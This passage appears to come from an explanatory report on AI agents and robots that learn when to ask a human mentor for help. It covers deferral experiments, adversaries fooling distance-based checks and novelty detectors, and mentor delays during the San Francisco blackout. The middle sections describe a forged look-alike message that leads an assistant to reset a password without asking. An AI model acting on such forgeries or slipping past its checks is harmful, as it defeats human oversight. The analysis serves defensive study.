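After further training on the interventions, the robot succeeded in 85% of 40 trials with the cup, compared with 35% for the original policy. In each of the six failures, it should have asked for help but chose an action that didn't work. The 85% guarantee is an average over tasks like those used for calibration, and it assumes that the predicted outcomes are correct.

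*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 19 simulated environments to test 23 methods for deciding when to hand over to an expert. The methods had to learn this without access to the expert, and then cope with unfamiliar tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy trained directly under the test conditions.

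### Contexts made to look familiar

Nobody tried to deceive the robots in the ring-threading, cable and cup experiments, but a fraudster would try to make a dangerous message resemble a safe one. Suppose the worker once reset a password after a genuine letter from a customer's employer, and the fraudster copies that letter, changing only the name and account number. If distance is based on wording, the forgery is very close to the genuine letter, so the assistant finds a close precedent and resets the password without asking.

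Local generalization is false for this measure of distance, so the theorems don't apply. A measure that included whether the employer really sent the letter would separate the two cases, but someone would have to build it. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with medical images. If the risk of cancer jumps when a spot exceeds 3 mm, a good measure must treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. Their learner needs exact distances, though it doesn't need to know the full representation. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains a major open problem.

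The random queries give some protection. If the assistant asks about 10% of messages at random, the fraudster can expect about nine successes before the first such query. That might be tolerable for small refunds, but it is far too late if the act is irreversible.

An adversary could also exploit learned detectors by searching for unfamiliar states in which all the networks agree, as happened by accident in the Freeway experiment of Goel and colleagues. Adding an estimate of risk may not help. Hoque and colleagues trust their estimate only in states close to its training data, but if an unfamiliar state passes the novelty check, the estimate is used without any relevant training data.

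### A slow or absent mentor

The theorems assume that the mentor answers every query before anything else happens. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed what can happen when answers are delayed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights in one day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and that the stopped cars raised concerns about robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff in an earthquake or fire.

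Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed the company's inability to help so many cars at once and said it should have suspended the service earlier.

A low average query rate doesn't prevent such a backlog, because one event can make every copy of a system ask for help at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each need a minute of help every 100 minutes. On average, ten people are busy, so a staff of 20 can easily keep up. If a blackout makes each car need a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs 200 people, and its staff can answer only a tenth of the requests.

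Delays also add a term to the regret. The proofs assign every queried step the mentor's level of safety, but until she answers, the learner faces the risk of waiting. If the learner makes 100,000 queries, 1% get no timely answer, and each of those adds a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the total added risk is about 10%, or 0.1. That is ten times the 0.01 that the one-dimensional rate gave for a million steps.

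The guarantee therefore requires a waiting action that is about as safe as the mentor's choice, and a car in the middle of a junction has no such action. Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the query budget when fewer people are available, such as during night shifts. This keeps the queue short only because the robot acts alone in states where it would have asked for help during the day.
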